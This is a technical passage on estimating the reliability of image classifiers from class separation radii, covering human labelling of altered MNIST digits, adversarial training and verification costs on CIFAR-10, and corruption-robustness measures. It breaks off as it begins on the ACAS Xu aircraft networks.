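At a radius of 0.5, the old and new strokes can be equally bright, and every image can become the same uniform grey. That grey image lies in the balls around images of all ten digits, so no single label can be correct for all ten. For the same reason, no collection of images with pixel values between 0 and 1 can have a separation radius above 0.5.

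If each pixel in a purely black and white image changes by less than 0.5, rounding every value to the nearer of 0 and 1 removes any faint second digit and recovers the original. A classifier that rounds its input first is therefore hard to mislead with small changes. But rounding can also remove changes that matter to a person. Jacobsen and colleagues show a 1 and an altered copy that a person reads as a 4, and the two become identical after rounding. The classifier gives both the same label, so by a person's reading it gets the 4 wrong.

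Separation keeps balls with different labels from overlapping, but it doesn't ensure that people agree with the centre's label everywhere in a ball. Jacobsen and Tramèr's group tested whether they do.

### How people labelled altered digits

The same five researchers wrote both papers. They wanted to find altered images that a robust network still gives the original label even though the correct label has changed, and they relied on people to judge the correct label.

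A program produced some of the pictures. For each of 100 random test images, it searched training images of other digits for a close match, trying small rotations, shifts, changes of size and slants. It then moved every pixel of the test image towards the match, by at most the permitted radius. Tramèr and colleagues also made pictures by hand, with one of the researchers redrawing 50 test digits in an image editor that enforced the same limit.

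Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. Their 2,000 judgements of altered digits covered at least 400 pictures, or about five judgements per picture. Everyone gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and over 90% agreed on the other two. An altered picture counted as changed if at least 70% of the people who saw it agreed on a new digit.

| How the picture was made | Radius | Share with a new label |
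|---|---|---|
| By program | 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand | 0.3 | 26% |
| By program | 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand | 0.4 | 88% |

The 21% figure needs correcting. Jacobsen and colleagues, who had tested only the program's pictures and only at 0.3, give the same figure in a table, but they write in the text that people agreed on a new digit for 14 pictures out of 100 and on the old digit for 74, with no clear majority for the other 12. The 21% probably includes pictures where a new digit was only the most common answer, which is the rule both papers use when they test the networks. If a clear majority is required, the share at radius 0.3 is 14%.

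Even 14% contradicts the assumption of an r-stable ground truth, since 0.3 is below the measured $r$ of 0.369. The handmade pictures suggest that the program missed many possible changes, especially at 0.4, so its figures are probably too low.

The experiments also tested a network trained to keep the same label throughout a ball. Other researchers had proved that, for 87% of the test images, no change of up to 0.4 could alter its correct answer. Tramèr and colleagues gave it the program's 100 pictures at that radius, and it returned the original label for 96 of them. It agreed with people's labels on only 63% of the 100 (the paper's introduction gives 60%) and on 12% of the pictures made by hand. The proof is valid, but it guarantees the wrong answer for many points inside the balls. Because 0.4 is larger than $r$, separation does not ensure a single label within that radius.

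The comparison between ordinary and robust networks is weaker evidence at 0.3 than at 0.4. At 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with people on seven (33%) of the 21 pictures with a new label, and an adversarially trained one agreed on none. In the earlier paper, the ordinary network also scored 0%. At 0.4, the ordinary network agreed with people on 51% of the 37 pictures with a new label, and the adversarially trained one on 16%.

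### Whether such pictures matter in use

A defender of the reliability model can reply that nobody will ever send the classifier a faded 3 with a faint 5 drawn over it, so its label has no effect on the pmi. Tramèr and colleagues accept the factual premise. They suggest that even an infinitely large MNIST might not contain their images, because its digits are centred, straightened and almost binary.

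They also give an artificial example of how a cleaned collection can make classes look more separated than they are. In a simplified version, each input has two features. The first is $+0.5$ or $-0.5$, and its sign is the correct label. The second is almost unrelated to the label outside the collection, but inside it is $+1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other, because cleaning removed the exceptions. Two examples from different classes are then 2 apart, so the measured $r$ is 1. But changing the first feature by just over 0.5 changes the correct label, so the measured radius is twice the radius within which the label is stable.

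Tramèr and colleagues suspect that the number of bright pixels is such a feature on MNIST. It should have little to do with whether a digit is an 8, but it predicts the dataset's 8s fairly well, and changes of up to 0.4 do not affect it.

The reply therefore holds for a classifier that only sees digits prepared like those in MNIST. A bank's scanner might receive forms on which somebody rubbed out one digit and wrote another over it. MNIST gives no evidence on how often that happens, and neither the smallest distance nor a profile fitted to MNIST would reveal it.

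### What uniform sampling does to the estimate

When the tester samples uniformly from a ball, as Dong and colleagues do, each pixel varies independently. A black pixel takes a random value between 0 and 0.3, and a white one between 0.7 and 1. The result looks like the original digit with static over it, and a person would almost always still read it as that digit.

Sampling like this practically never produces a second digit. Suppose a faint second digit needs 25 particular background pixels to rise above 0.2. Each has a one in three chance, so the chance that all 25 do is $(1/3)^{25}$, or about one in 850 billion. A million samples from each of the 70,000 balls would have about an 8% chance of including one such picture, even without requiring the original strokes to fade.

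The label changes that people saw therefore have almost no effect on the estimate. The error from giving a whole ball one label can't exceed the share of the ball that has another label, and under uniform sampling that share is close to zero. The r-stable assumption is false as stated, but the calculation only requires nearly all the volume of the ball to have one label. The label changes would matter if a formal proof replaced the sampling, because a proof for the whole ball would require the classifier to give the redrawn digits their old label too.

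Uniform sampling also makes the test easy for the classifier. In a network whose score is a weighted sum of the 784 pixel values, with weights of equal size, an attacker who may change each pixel by $\varepsilon$ can push all 784 terms in the same direction and move the score by $784\,\varepsilon$ times the weight. Uniform random changes between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ mostly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of $\varepsilon\sqrt{784/3}$, or about $16\,\varepsilon$, times the weight. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel therefore typically moves the score about as much as an attack of 0.006 per pixel. Equal weights make this contrast as large as it can be, and real networks are not simple sums, but the example helps to explain how an attack of 0.198 per pixel can mislead the ordinary network on average while random points around one digit almost never do.

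Static also differs from the variation in handwriting. A slightly thicker stroke, a different slant or a shift of one pixel changes some pixels from black to white, which moves the image outside a ball of radius 0.3. Most new digits therefore fall outside every ball, as the average distances between images suggested. The estimate measures how well the network resists static added to digits already collected, and the assessor has to assume that the network does equally well on new ones.

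An assessor could replace the static with realistic variation, which Dong and colleagues allow where the evidence supports it. The assessor could then no longer assume that the centre's label is correct for every sample, because realistic variation could include overwritten digits. People would have to label samples again, and Tramèr and colleagues needed 4,000 judgements for roughly 500 pictures.

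## CIFAR-10: a cell radius of 0.1 and the cost of checking

A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, three colour values for each of its 32 by 32 pixels. The measured separation radius is 0.106, and Dong and colleagues chose balls of radius 0.100. That leaves a margin of 0.006, less than a tenth of the margin on MNIST. Two such balls overlap if their centres are fewer than 51 steps apart on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, and the closest known pair is 54 steps apart. Since the smallest distance found fell each time researchers compared more images, a larger collection could well contain a pair fewer than 51 steps apart.

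The balls are still large by the standards of robustness research. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for networks that resist attacks, lets an attacker change each CIFAR-10 pixel value by at most 8/255, or 0.031. The reliability estimate uses a radius 3.2 times as large.

### An accurate network and a robust one

Dong and colleagues trained the same 15-million-parameter network design twice, once on the original photographs and once with adversarial training. The training attacks took ten steps of at most 2/255 each. Starting from the original photograph, ten such steps can change a pixel value by at most 0.078, so the attacks probably did not reach the edge of a ball of radius 0.1.

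| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Training error | 0.0190 | 0.0013 |
| Test error | 0.0854 | 0.1628 |
| Estimated pmi with 25,000 balls | 0.3152 | 0.0968 |
| Average smallest misleading change (DeepFool) | 0.0318 | 0.3368 |

Adversarial training nearly doubled the test error but cut the estimated pmi to less than a third of its previous value, so an assessor would install the adversarially trained network if choosing by pmi but not if choosing by test error.

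The ordinary network's pmi is 3.7 times its test error, whereas on MNIST the pmi was far below the test error for both networks. This is partly because the operational profile that Dong and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 is flatter, so a few heavily weighted pictures do not dominate the average. The ordinary network is also much worse at handling noise. It mislabelled 42% of the random points in the ball around one photograph, compared with a proportion below $10^{-18}$ for an MNIST digit. For the same photograph, the adversarially trained network's proportion was $1.92 \times 10^{-22}$.

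Which network is better depends on how many inputs are noisy. Suppose that a share $q$ of the inputs carry random noise of up to 0.1 per pixel value and that the rest are as clean as the test images. If the pmi is the error rate on the noisy inputs, the overall error is $0.0854 + 0.2298\,q$ for the ordinary network and $0.1628 - 0.0660\,q$ for the adversarially trained one. The two are equal when $q$ is 0.26, so adversarial training lowers the overall error only if more than about a quarter of the inputs are that noisy.

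Even this probably makes the adversarially trained network look more reliable than it is, because it had almost memorised its training photographs. If the balls came from all 60,000 photographs in the collection, five in six were centred on training images. Over the whole collection, the ordinary network mislabels 3.0% of unaltered photographs and the adversarially trained one 2.8%, which hides the second network's doubled test error. An assessor interested in new photographs would draw balls around test images only. The second network's pmi would then probably be nearer 0.16 than 0.10, because noise rarely corrects a wrong answer.

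The DeepFool average of 0.3368 also looks too high. For two correctly labelled pictures from different classes, the smallest misleading changes add up to at most the distance between the pictures, because the regions in which the classifier's answer stays the same can't overlap. The nearest differently labelled training image is 0.479 away on average, so even for a perfect classifier the smallest misleading change would typically be at most about 0.24. DeepFool must have missed smaller changes for many of the pictures, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that it does not always find the smallest one.

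Their experiment with a wheeled robot shows the opposite risk. The robot detected five kinds of traffic sign, and adversarial training lowered its average detection score on test images from 0.988 to 0.801, where 1 is perfect. For one-way signs, the score fell from 0.990 to 0.520. Dong and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can harm reliability when it reduces accuracy too much. Their rough equation for reliability is generalisability times robustness.

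An assessor need not choose between these two kinds of training, because the pmi depends on the share of misclassified points, not on the worst point. Zhao describes a training scheme that adds randomly perturbed pictures to the training set. It significantly raised the share of correct answers within the balls but gave little or no protection against attacks, which does not matter if nobody will attack the system.

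### Cells, balls and hours

With cells of radius 0.1, a full grid needs five intervals for each of the 3,072 pixel values. The table compares this with MNIST and with the computation needed to test one ball around each training image.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers per image | 784 | 3,072 |
| Cell radius | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Intervals per number | 2 | 5 |
| Cells in a full grid | $2^{784}$, about $10^{236}$ | $5^{3072}$, about $10^{2147}$ |
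| Training images | 60,000 | 50,000 |
| Time per ball | 0.43 seconds | 6.74 seconds |
| Time for one ball per training image | 7 hours | 3.9 days |

Dong and colleagues measured the times on a computer with one Nvidia A100 graphics processor. Checking a CIFAR-10 ball takes 16 times as long as checking an MNIST ball, mainly because the CIFAR-10 network is much larger, with 15 million parameters compared with 203,530.

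Reducing the radius from 0.1 to 0.05 would require ten intervals per pixel value and give the grid $10^{3072}$ cells, about $10^{925}$ times as many. Testing one ball per image would still take about 3.9 days, because the number of images is the same, but the balls would cover much less of the input space. The 50,000 balls of radius 0.1 fill less than one part in $10^{2142}$ of that space, and each halving of the radius divides that share by another $10^{925}$.

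No computer could check the whole grid, so Dong and colleagues use the sampled estimate, the weighted average over $k$ randomly drawn balls. For CIFAR-10 they drew 25,000 balls, and checking them would take about 47 hours at 6.74 seconds each.

The precision of this average depends on $k$ and hardly at all on the size of the input space. Because each unastuteness lies between 0 and 1, the variance formula that Dong and colleagues use can never exceed

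$$\frac{\hat\lambda\,(1-\hat\lambda)}{k-1},$$

where $\hat\lambda$ is the estimated pmi. For the ordinary network this gives a standard error of at most 0.003 and an upper bound at 97.5% confidence of no more than 0.321. About 8,300 balls, or 15 hours of computing, would be enough to bring the error bar to one percentage point either way. Reducing it to a tenth of that would take a hundred times as many balls, more than there are photographs in the collection.

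As before, the error bar covers only the luck of the draw among collected photographs, not what the collection left out.

### Why a larger ball is harder to prove

Dong and colleagues also ran a formal verification tool on the ball of radius 0.1 around one photograph, and it could not prove either network correct. They did not run it on all the sampled balls because it would have taken too much computation.

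For the ordinary network, no tool could have proved the ball around that photograph free of errors, because DeepFool had found a misleading change of only 0.019. A larger ball is more likely to contain an error, which makes a proof impossible. The tool also failed on the adversarially trained network, but the smallest misleading change that DeepFool found there was 0.21, well outside the ball, so a proof may exist that the tool was too imprecise to find.

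Such tools typically bound the values inside the network. Many networks consist largely of units that compute a weighted sum of their inputs and output that sum if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. The tool calculates lower and upper bounds on each unit's sum over all pictures in the ball. If both bounds are positive or both are negative, the unit acts as a linear function and the tool can treat it exactly.

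If the range includes zero, the tool replaces the bent function with a simpler region that contains it, called a relaxation. Suppose the sum can be anything from $-a$ to $a$. The upper edge of the region is then a straight line from $(-a, 0)$ to $(a, a)$. When the sum is 0, the true output is 0, but the region includes outputs up to $a/2$. This excess grows with the range.

A rough calculation shows how quickly the excess builds up. Suppose that the sums in one layer are spread evenly between $-1$ and $1$ for the central picture, and that moving within the ball can shift each sum by up to $w$. The ranges of a share $w$ of the units then include zero, and the relaxation's largest excess for these units is $w/3$ on average. Averaged over the whole layer, the excess is

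$$w \cdot \frac{w}{3} = \frac{w^2}{3}.$$

In the first layer, $w$ is proportional to the radius, so doubling the radius quadruples the excess, and going from 8/255 to 0.1 multiplies the excess by about ten. Each later layer starts from the loosened ranges of the layer before it and loosens them further, so the bounds for a deep network can become too wide to rule out any label.

The tool can recover precision by taking a unit whose range includes zero and treating the positive and negative halves separately, which makes the analysis exact for that unit. This method, called branch and bound, can double the number of cases with every split, so 30 splits can produce about a billion. With a larger ball, the tool has more units to split and less time for each case.

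In the two-dimensional example, a tool that verifies only part of a cell can still help, because an assessor can count the rest as error. A verified square with 99% of the cell's radius would cover 98% of the cell.

The same proof is almost useless in 3,072 dimensions. A cube with 99% of the cell's radius fills $0.99^{3072}$ of the cell's volume, or about 4 parts in $10^{14}$, so the assessor would have to record an unastuteness of almost 1. Covering half of the volume would require a proof that reaches 99.98% of the radius. A proof for an image classifier is therefore useful in this model only if it covers the entire cell, so the assessor has to choose a cell radius that the tool can reach.

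### The radii that tools handle in 2026

The annual verification competition for neural networks gives the best public picture of what verification tools can do. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and eleven submitted tools in 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of CIFAR-10 problems with a radius of 1/255, or about 0.004, which is one step on the pixel scale and about a twenty-fifth of the cell radius of 0.1.

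The team behind the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proposed these problems, which use two vision transformers, a newer type of network with more complicated internal functions. Because transformers are hard to verify, the team made them shallow and narrow, with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, about 1/200 as many as the network that Dong and colleagues assessed. The two transformers label only 60% and 62% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly.

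A tool has 100 seconds per picture. The team first removed the pictures for which an attack succeeded and those that a simple bounding method could already verify. The remaining 100 per network are hard to either attack or verify, so problems at a radius of 1/255 are still hard for small transformers, but this radius is not a limit for every network. The limit can be much higher for simpler networks and images, as the proofs for MNIST at a radius of 0.4 showed.

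An assessor could accept the smaller radius and use cells of radius 1/255. A grid would then need 128 intervals per pixel value, or about $10^{6473}$ cells in total. Checking one ball around each training image would take 58 days if every proof used the full 100 seconds. Each proof would cover only images that differ from the original by at most one step in each pixel value, which is less than most cameras' noise.

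Randomised smoothing offers another kind of guarantee and works for networks of any design. The method adds random noise to a picture many times, takes the classifier's most common answer, and calculates a Euclidean distance within which that answer can't change. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) point out in *RRISE* that this can require 100,000 runs of the network per picture, and that certifying 50,000 large photographs in the original work took more than 1,500 hours on one graphics processor. They train a second network to predict the result in a single run. The computation saved exceeds the computation used for training after about 100,000 pictures, twice as many as the CIFAR-10 training set contains.

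The guarantee also covers a ball, which is the wrong shape for a cubic cell. The corners of a cube of radius 0.1 in 3,072 dimensions are $0.1\sqrt{3072}$, or 5.5, from its centre in Euclidean distance. The closest differently labelled pair that Risse's group found among 10,000 CIFAR-10 images was only 3.6 apart, so a guarantee that reached the corners of the cell around one image would give the other the wrong label. Reaching the corners would also require extreme noise. If all 100,000 noisy copies received the same answer, the guaranteed distance at 99.9% confidence would be 3.8 times the standard deviation of the noise. A distance of 5.5 would therefore require a standard deviation of 1.45 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, which would obscure most of the photograph.

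### Accuracy under attack at 8/255

Attacks give a more optimistic picture of robustness than proofs, because they can find failures but cannot rule them out. The usual test is AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that RobustBench uses for its rankings. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network that labelled 73.71% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly under AutoAttack at 8/255. This was a record at the time, up from 71.07%.

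The same network labelled 93.68% of the clean test images correctly, compared with 91.46% for the *ordinary* network of Dong and colleagues. Robustness therefore did not require the loss of accuracy seen in their experiment, at least at the smaller radius. This fits the view of Yang and colleagues that robust training fails mainly because it generalises badly. To get their result, however, Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 500 million images, most of them synthetic.

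They also fitted curves that predict robustness from the size of the network, the amount of training data and the quality of the synthetic images. Predicted robustness levels off at about 90%, even with unlimited data as good as CIFAR-10 itself. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or by their estimate some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors of the day.

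For more than a quarter of the test images, a change within 8/255 could still mislead the best network of 2024. A ball of radius 0.1 contains the ball of radius 8/255 around the same image, so the share is at least as large at radius 0.1. For these images, it is impossible to prove that the network is correct throughout the cell. At the cell radius that separation allows, an assessor can only estimate the share of wrong answers by sampling.

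### Whether people still see the same object

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that the images, not the networks, caused the 90% ceiling. They took the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under attack and showed the attacked versions to three members of the research team and to the language model GPT-4. The three people also labelled the unaltered originals afterwards.

On average, the people labelled about 64% of the attacked pictures correctly. If they made no mistakes on the 7,371 pictures the network got right, their accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling. GPT-4 would score 85.31% on the same assumption.

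The group counted a picture as valid if two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. That left 727 invalid pictures, or 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of these, the network and most raters chose the same wrong label because the attack had made the picture look like another animal or vehicle. The others no longer showed any clear object. Removing the 727 pictures raises the network's accuracy under attack from 73.71% to 79.49%.

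This study was small, and its raters knew its purpose. Not every failure was due to the attack. The raters' accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked pictures than on the originals, which means they got between 11% and 15% of the originals wrong, depending on whether the 25% is in percentage points or a proportional drop. Some of the 727 pictures were probably hard to recognise even before the attack, because CIFAR-10 photographs are tiny and a network tends to fail on the same blurred or cropped ones that people find hard to recognise.

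Other features of the study would make the count too low. AutoAttack is designed to mislead a network and changes what people see only by accident, and nobody checked the 7,371 pictures on which the attack failed. Someone who set out to change the correct label, as Tramèr and colleagues did by hand on digits, might succeed much more often. Bartoldson and colleagues also review earlier experiments in which pictures made by attacking a robust network fooled people more easily than those made by attacking an ordinary one.

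People thus disagreed with the original label at a distance of 0.031, although the r-stable assumption requires that label to hold out to 0.1. Every cell of radius 0.1 around one of these pictures therefore contains a point that people would label differently from its centre, unless the original picture was already unclear. This does not change the measured distance, because the altered pictures are not in the dataset.

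As with the digits, the harm to a sampled estimate is probably small, because random noise almost never reproduces a coordinated change. The noise could still blur a tiny photograph until people can't recognize it, but the study didn't test that.

Label changes matter more for training, because an adversarially trained network learns to keep the original label even on copies that look like something else. Bartoldson and colleagues found early signs that training attacks create such copies even at 8/255. Training at the full cell radius of 0.1, in the hope of proving entire cells correct, would teach the network many more wrong labels. A successful proof would then certify those mistakes, as it did for the digits.

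## Class distance as the noise level in corruption tests

Most robustness tests use a conventional noise level, such as 8/255 for CIFAR-10. In 2022, Siedel, Vock and colleagues took the level from the data instead, adding random noise up to the separation radius $r$ (*Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*). They also trained classifiers with many amounts of noise, so their results show whether classifiers do well at radius $r$.

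The group works at the German Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health and the University of Stuttgart. European law requires a risk assessment for machinery, so manufacturers that build a classifier into a machine need an estimate of how often the classifier fails. The group therefore studies corruption robustness, which is resistance to random changes in the input, and leaves deliberate attacks to security specialists.

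### The measure and an example

The tester halves the separation distance to get $r$, then measures the classifier's accuracy on the original test examples, $A_{\text{clean}}$, and its accuracy on noisy copies of them, $A_r$. In a noisy copy, every value changes by a random amount between $-r$ and $r$, with all amounts equally likely. The measure, which the group calls Minimal Separation Corruption Robustness (MSCR), is

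$$\text{MSCR} = \frac{A_r - A_{\text{clean}}}{A_{\text{clean}}}.$$

Suppose a classifier labels 9,000 of 10,000 test images correctly, and 8,100 of the 10,000 noisy copies. Its MSCR is $(0.81 - 0.90)/0.90 = -0.10$, meaning it gets 10% fewer images right with noise. A second classifier that gets 6,000 right with or without noise has a better MSCR of 0, but makes about twice as many mistakes on the noisy copies. MSCR is designed to leave out accuracy, so an assessor needs $A_{\text{clean}}$ as well.

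Siedel and colleagues interpret a negative value as an avoidable loss. The theorem of Yang's group implies that some classifier could label every noisy copy correctly. That classifier would have to know the test images, because the group measured the CIFAR-10 distance over the training and test images together.

The noise level also depends on how many images the tester compares. Comparing 10,000 images, as Risse's group did, would give a CIFAR-10 radius of 0.135 instead of 0.106. Interpolating between the published accuracies suggests that an ordinary network would classify about 45% of the noisy images correctly at 0.135, compared with 59% at 0.106. The same network's MSCR would change from −35% to about −51%. On SVHN with its duplicated photograph included, the radius and every classifier's MSCR would be 0.

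The quantity $1 - A_r$ is the average unastuteness of balls of radius $r$ around the test images. On CIFAR-10, one noisy copy of each of the 10,000 test images is enough to estimate this average with a standard error of at most half a percentage point. The test takes 10,000 runs of the network, far fewer than assessing each ball separately. It can't give the unastuteness of any single ball, and it would miss error rates far below one in 10,000.

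### Datasets, models and noise levels

The two-dimensional experiment used 4,674 points provided by Zhao's group. The classifier was a random forest, in which 100 decision trees vote on each point's class, each using a series of threshold tests on the point's coordinates. The group repeated the experiment 1,200 times with ten noisy copies of each test point. For CIFAR-10, it trained a large convolutional network 20 times at each noise level. It also tried two other sets of points and noise measured in Euclidean distance, and reports similar results.

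The group gives 0.008026 as the smallest distance between the two colours, and so 0.004013 as $r$. Zhao and colleagues obtained 0.004013 for evidently the same dataset, but describe it as the minimum distance between differently labelled points. One of the two descriptions is wrong by a factor of two. If the larger distance is right, a grid of 125 by 125 cells would have satisfied separation in the Siemens example, and the published grid has four times as many cells as necessary.

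The noise results favour the larger distance. If data points were spread evenly right up to the border between the colours, the accuracy lost to noise would be proportional to the noise. The forest trained with noise of 0.007 lost 5.2 percentage points at a test noise of 0.03, so it would have lost about 0.7 percentage points at 0.004013. It lost 0.055, which suggests that very few data points lie within 0.004 of the border.

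### Where accuracy peaked

Training on noisy copies teaches a classifier to keep the same label around each example. If noise up to $r$ is harmless and larger noise creates conflicting labels, accuracy should rise until the training noise reaches $r$ and then fall. These are the results for the two-dimensional data, with all accuracies in per cent:

| Training noise | Multiple of $r$ | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with test noise $r$ | MSCR (%) |
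|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 99.531 | 99.405 | −0.126 |
| 0.002 | 0.5 | 99.699 | 99.583 | −0.116 |
| 0.004013 | 1 | 99.748 | 99.669 | −0.080 |
| 0.007 | 1.7 | 99.784 | 99.729 | −0.055 |
| 0.010 | 2.5 | 99.769 | 99.716 | −0.053 |
| 0.015 | 3.7 | 99.504 | 99.486 | −0.018 |
| 0.030 | 7.5 | 97.347 | 97.435 | +0.090 |

Accuracy peaked at a training noise level of 0.007, which the group rounds to twice $r$. At that level, the forest made fewer than half as many mistakes as it did without training noise. Its accuracy at 0.010 was almost the same, so the true peak could be anywhere between $r$ and about 2.5 times $r$.

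On CIFAR-10 the peak was on the other side of $r$:

| Training noise | Multiple of $r$ | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with test noise $r$ | MSCR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 91.68 | 59.26 | −35.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 91.93 | 60.70 | −34.0 |
| 0.02 | 0.19 | 91.92 | 67.53 | −26.5 |
| 0.03 | 0.28 | 91.31 | 74.14 | −18.8 |
| 0.05 | 0.47 | 90.43 | 83.78 | −7.3 |
| 0.07 | 0.66 | 88.65 | 88.26 | −0.4 |
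| 0.106 | 1 | 86.05 | 88.19 | +2.5 |
| 0.15 | 1.4 | 81.99 | 84.18 | +2.7 |

(The published table prints 67.534 for both 0.01 and 0.02 in the fourth column. The MSCR of the network with training noise of 0.01 implies 60.70, so the first of these is a misprint.)

Accuracy on clean images was highest with training noise of 0.01 or 0.02, at most a fifth of $r$. The gain over ordinary training was only a quarter of a percentage point, and the group says that 20 runs were too few to confirm it. The loss at larger noise is much clearer. Training with noise equal to $r$ gave an error rate on clean images 5.6 percentage points higher than training without noise. The MSCR kept rising as accuracy fell, so the least accurate network had the best value.

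The ordinary network lost 4.9 points of accuracy for every extra 0.01 of test noise, both just below $r$ (0.106) and just above it. Siedel and colleagues note that one might have expected a sudden drop at $r$, and they conclude that other noise levels would work equally well for measuring robustness.

### Testing the explanations

For the two-dimensional data, the group suggests that most points are much farther from the other colour than the closest pair, so noise somewhat above $r$ rarely creates a wrong label. Consistent with this, the best forest mislabelled only 0.46% of the noisy copies at a test noise of 0.007, so few copies can have crossed the border. At 0.03 the best forest mislabelled 5.3%, and forests trained with that much noise also did worse on clean points.

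The best level of training noise depends on the learning method as well as the data. On the same dataset, a random forest was most accurate at a training noise of 0.007, while a nearest-neighbour classifier had no clear best value because its accuracy barely changed between 0 and 0.007. The nearest-neighbour classifier already puts its border halfway between the classes, so noisy copies of the training points add almost nothing. A random forest places its borders less precisely and gains from the extra points.

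By the same reasoning, the peak on CIFAR-10 should be above $r$, because the average photograph is 0.479 from its nearest differently labelled neighbour. Conflicting labels can't explain why accuracy fell so much earlier. If two photographs differ by 0.05 in each of their 3,072 values, then with noise of 0.15 the share of noisy copies of one that could also be copies of the other is $(1 - 0.05/0.3)^{3072}$, or about $10^{-243}$. Overlaps matter much sooner in two dimensions, where two points at the same height and 0.008 apart share 43% of their noisy copies at a noise level of 0.007.

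The group attributes its CIFAR-10 result to the difficulty of training classifiers for high-dimensional data at such large radii. This fits Prach and Lampert's formula, which, with a margin equal to $r$, requires about 2.3 million points in the two-dimensional case, roughly 500 times the number in the dataset, and $37 \times 10^{3072}$ images for CIFAR-10. However, their worst-case bound does not predict how well a network will perform on clean images or under random noise.

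The networks probably did better on noisy images because they had adapted to noise in training. Every network trained with noise of 0.03 or more scored highest when the test images had exactly the same amount of noise. The network trained at 0.106 classified 88.19% of the noisy images correctly but only 86.05% of the clean ones. The group attributes such gains to misclassified images, which tend to lie near a border and can cross to the right side by luck, but luck would not make the best test level match the training level so consistently. Mixing clean images into the training might recover some of the two points lost on clean images.

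Even at its best noise level, that network was 3.7 points less accurate than the best network on clean images. The experiment can't show whether this loss comes from the difficulty of training or from noise hiding detail in small photographs. Balls of radius 0.106 contain no known label conflicts, but no network in the study correctly labelled more than 88.3% of the points sampled from them.

### Testing at one radius, training at another

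A cell radius is a testing radius, since it determines which inputs the assessor draws. Training noise is a way of producing a good classifier, and the best amount can differ from the test radius. The CIFAR-10 results give the best training noise for each test level:

| Test noise | Best training noise | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 91.93 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 91.96 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 91.87 |
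| 0.03 | 0.02 | 91.61 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 90.83 |
| 0.07 | 0.05 | 90.07 |
| 0.106 | 0.07 | 88.26 |
| 0.15 | 0.106 | 86.13 |

Training noise slightly above the test noise worked best when the test noise was small, and training noise below it worked best when the test noise was large. Some of these differences could be due to chance. At a test noise of 0.106, for example, training at 0.07 and at 0.106 gave almost the same accuracy.

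The peak on clean images is therefore no reason to shrink the cells to 0.02, but it does show that the cell radius affects which network an assessor would choose. Testing at $r$ favours the network trained at 0.07. If the pictures in use carry noise of at most 0.01, that network mislabels 11.3% of them, while the one trained at 0.02 mislabels 8.0%. If the noise reaches 0.106, their error rates are 11.7% and 32.5% respectively. The assessor can't determine which case applies from the distance between classes, because it contains no information about the camera. Siedel and colleagues recommend testing with the corruptions of the actual application where these are known.

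### Later work by the group

The group's next study, *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions* (Siedel, Shao and colleagues, 2023), tested noise that people can hardly see instead of noise at the separation radius. The researchers chose the levels by looking at a small set of noisy images, and for L-infinity noise on CIFAR-10 they settled on 0.01, about a tenth of $r$. Averaged over six kinds of barely visible noise, an ordinary network's error rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 5.4% to about 6.3%, a relative increase of 17%.

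The same study casts doubt on the small accuracy gain reported in 2022. Training with L-infinity noise of 0.02 raised the error on clean images by 1.5 percentage points, averaged over three network designs and both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The two results are not directly comparable, because this average includes CIFAR-100 and the training lasted 150 passes through the data instead of 30. Still, training without noise may be best for accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images.

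Networks trained on noise with a small Euclidean-style norm, which is spread less evenly over the pixels, withstood L-infinity noise (points drawn from a cube) better than networks trained on L-infinity noise. Resistance to such noise also carries over poorly to other corruptions. Training at 0.02 cut the average error on a benchmark of 19 realistic corruptions by 2.7 points, but by only 0.3 points on the 15 that are not pixel noise, such as blur. A reliability estimate based on uniform samples from cubic cells would reflect the improvement on noise but provide little information about blur.

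By 2025 the group was measuring robustness on benchmarks of this kind. *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025) reports 93.54% accuracy on the corrupted version of CIFAR-10 for classifiers trained on computer-generated images and images given the textures of paintings. The paper cites the 2022 measure only as an example of a theoretically motivated corruption. The benchmark fixes five severities for each corruption, so the noise level is again a convention. The group's research page, *Corruption Robustness*, lists meaningful severities among the things researchers still need to develop.

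## ACAS Xu: regions whose size follows the data

The experiments so far gave every cell of a dataset the same radius, with an upper limit set by the closest pair of differently labelled images. Researchers who check small neural networks for aircraft have instead used regions of different sizes, which are large where examples with one label fill a wide area and small near a boundary between labels.

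The US Federal Aviation Administration's ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It looks up its advice in a large table, and researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate that table using less memory. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, the angle between the two headings, and the two speeds. It returns one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Each network has about 13,000 parameters, compared with 15 million for the CIFAR-10 network of Dong and colleagues.

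r-separation fails here for the same reason as in the Siemens square. Every encounter between two aircraft has a correct advisory, so the areas with different advisories touch. In the data, the closest differently labelled examples are neighbouring entries of the table, and a single radius small enough to separate them would require at least one cell per entry.

### How DeepSafe forms a region

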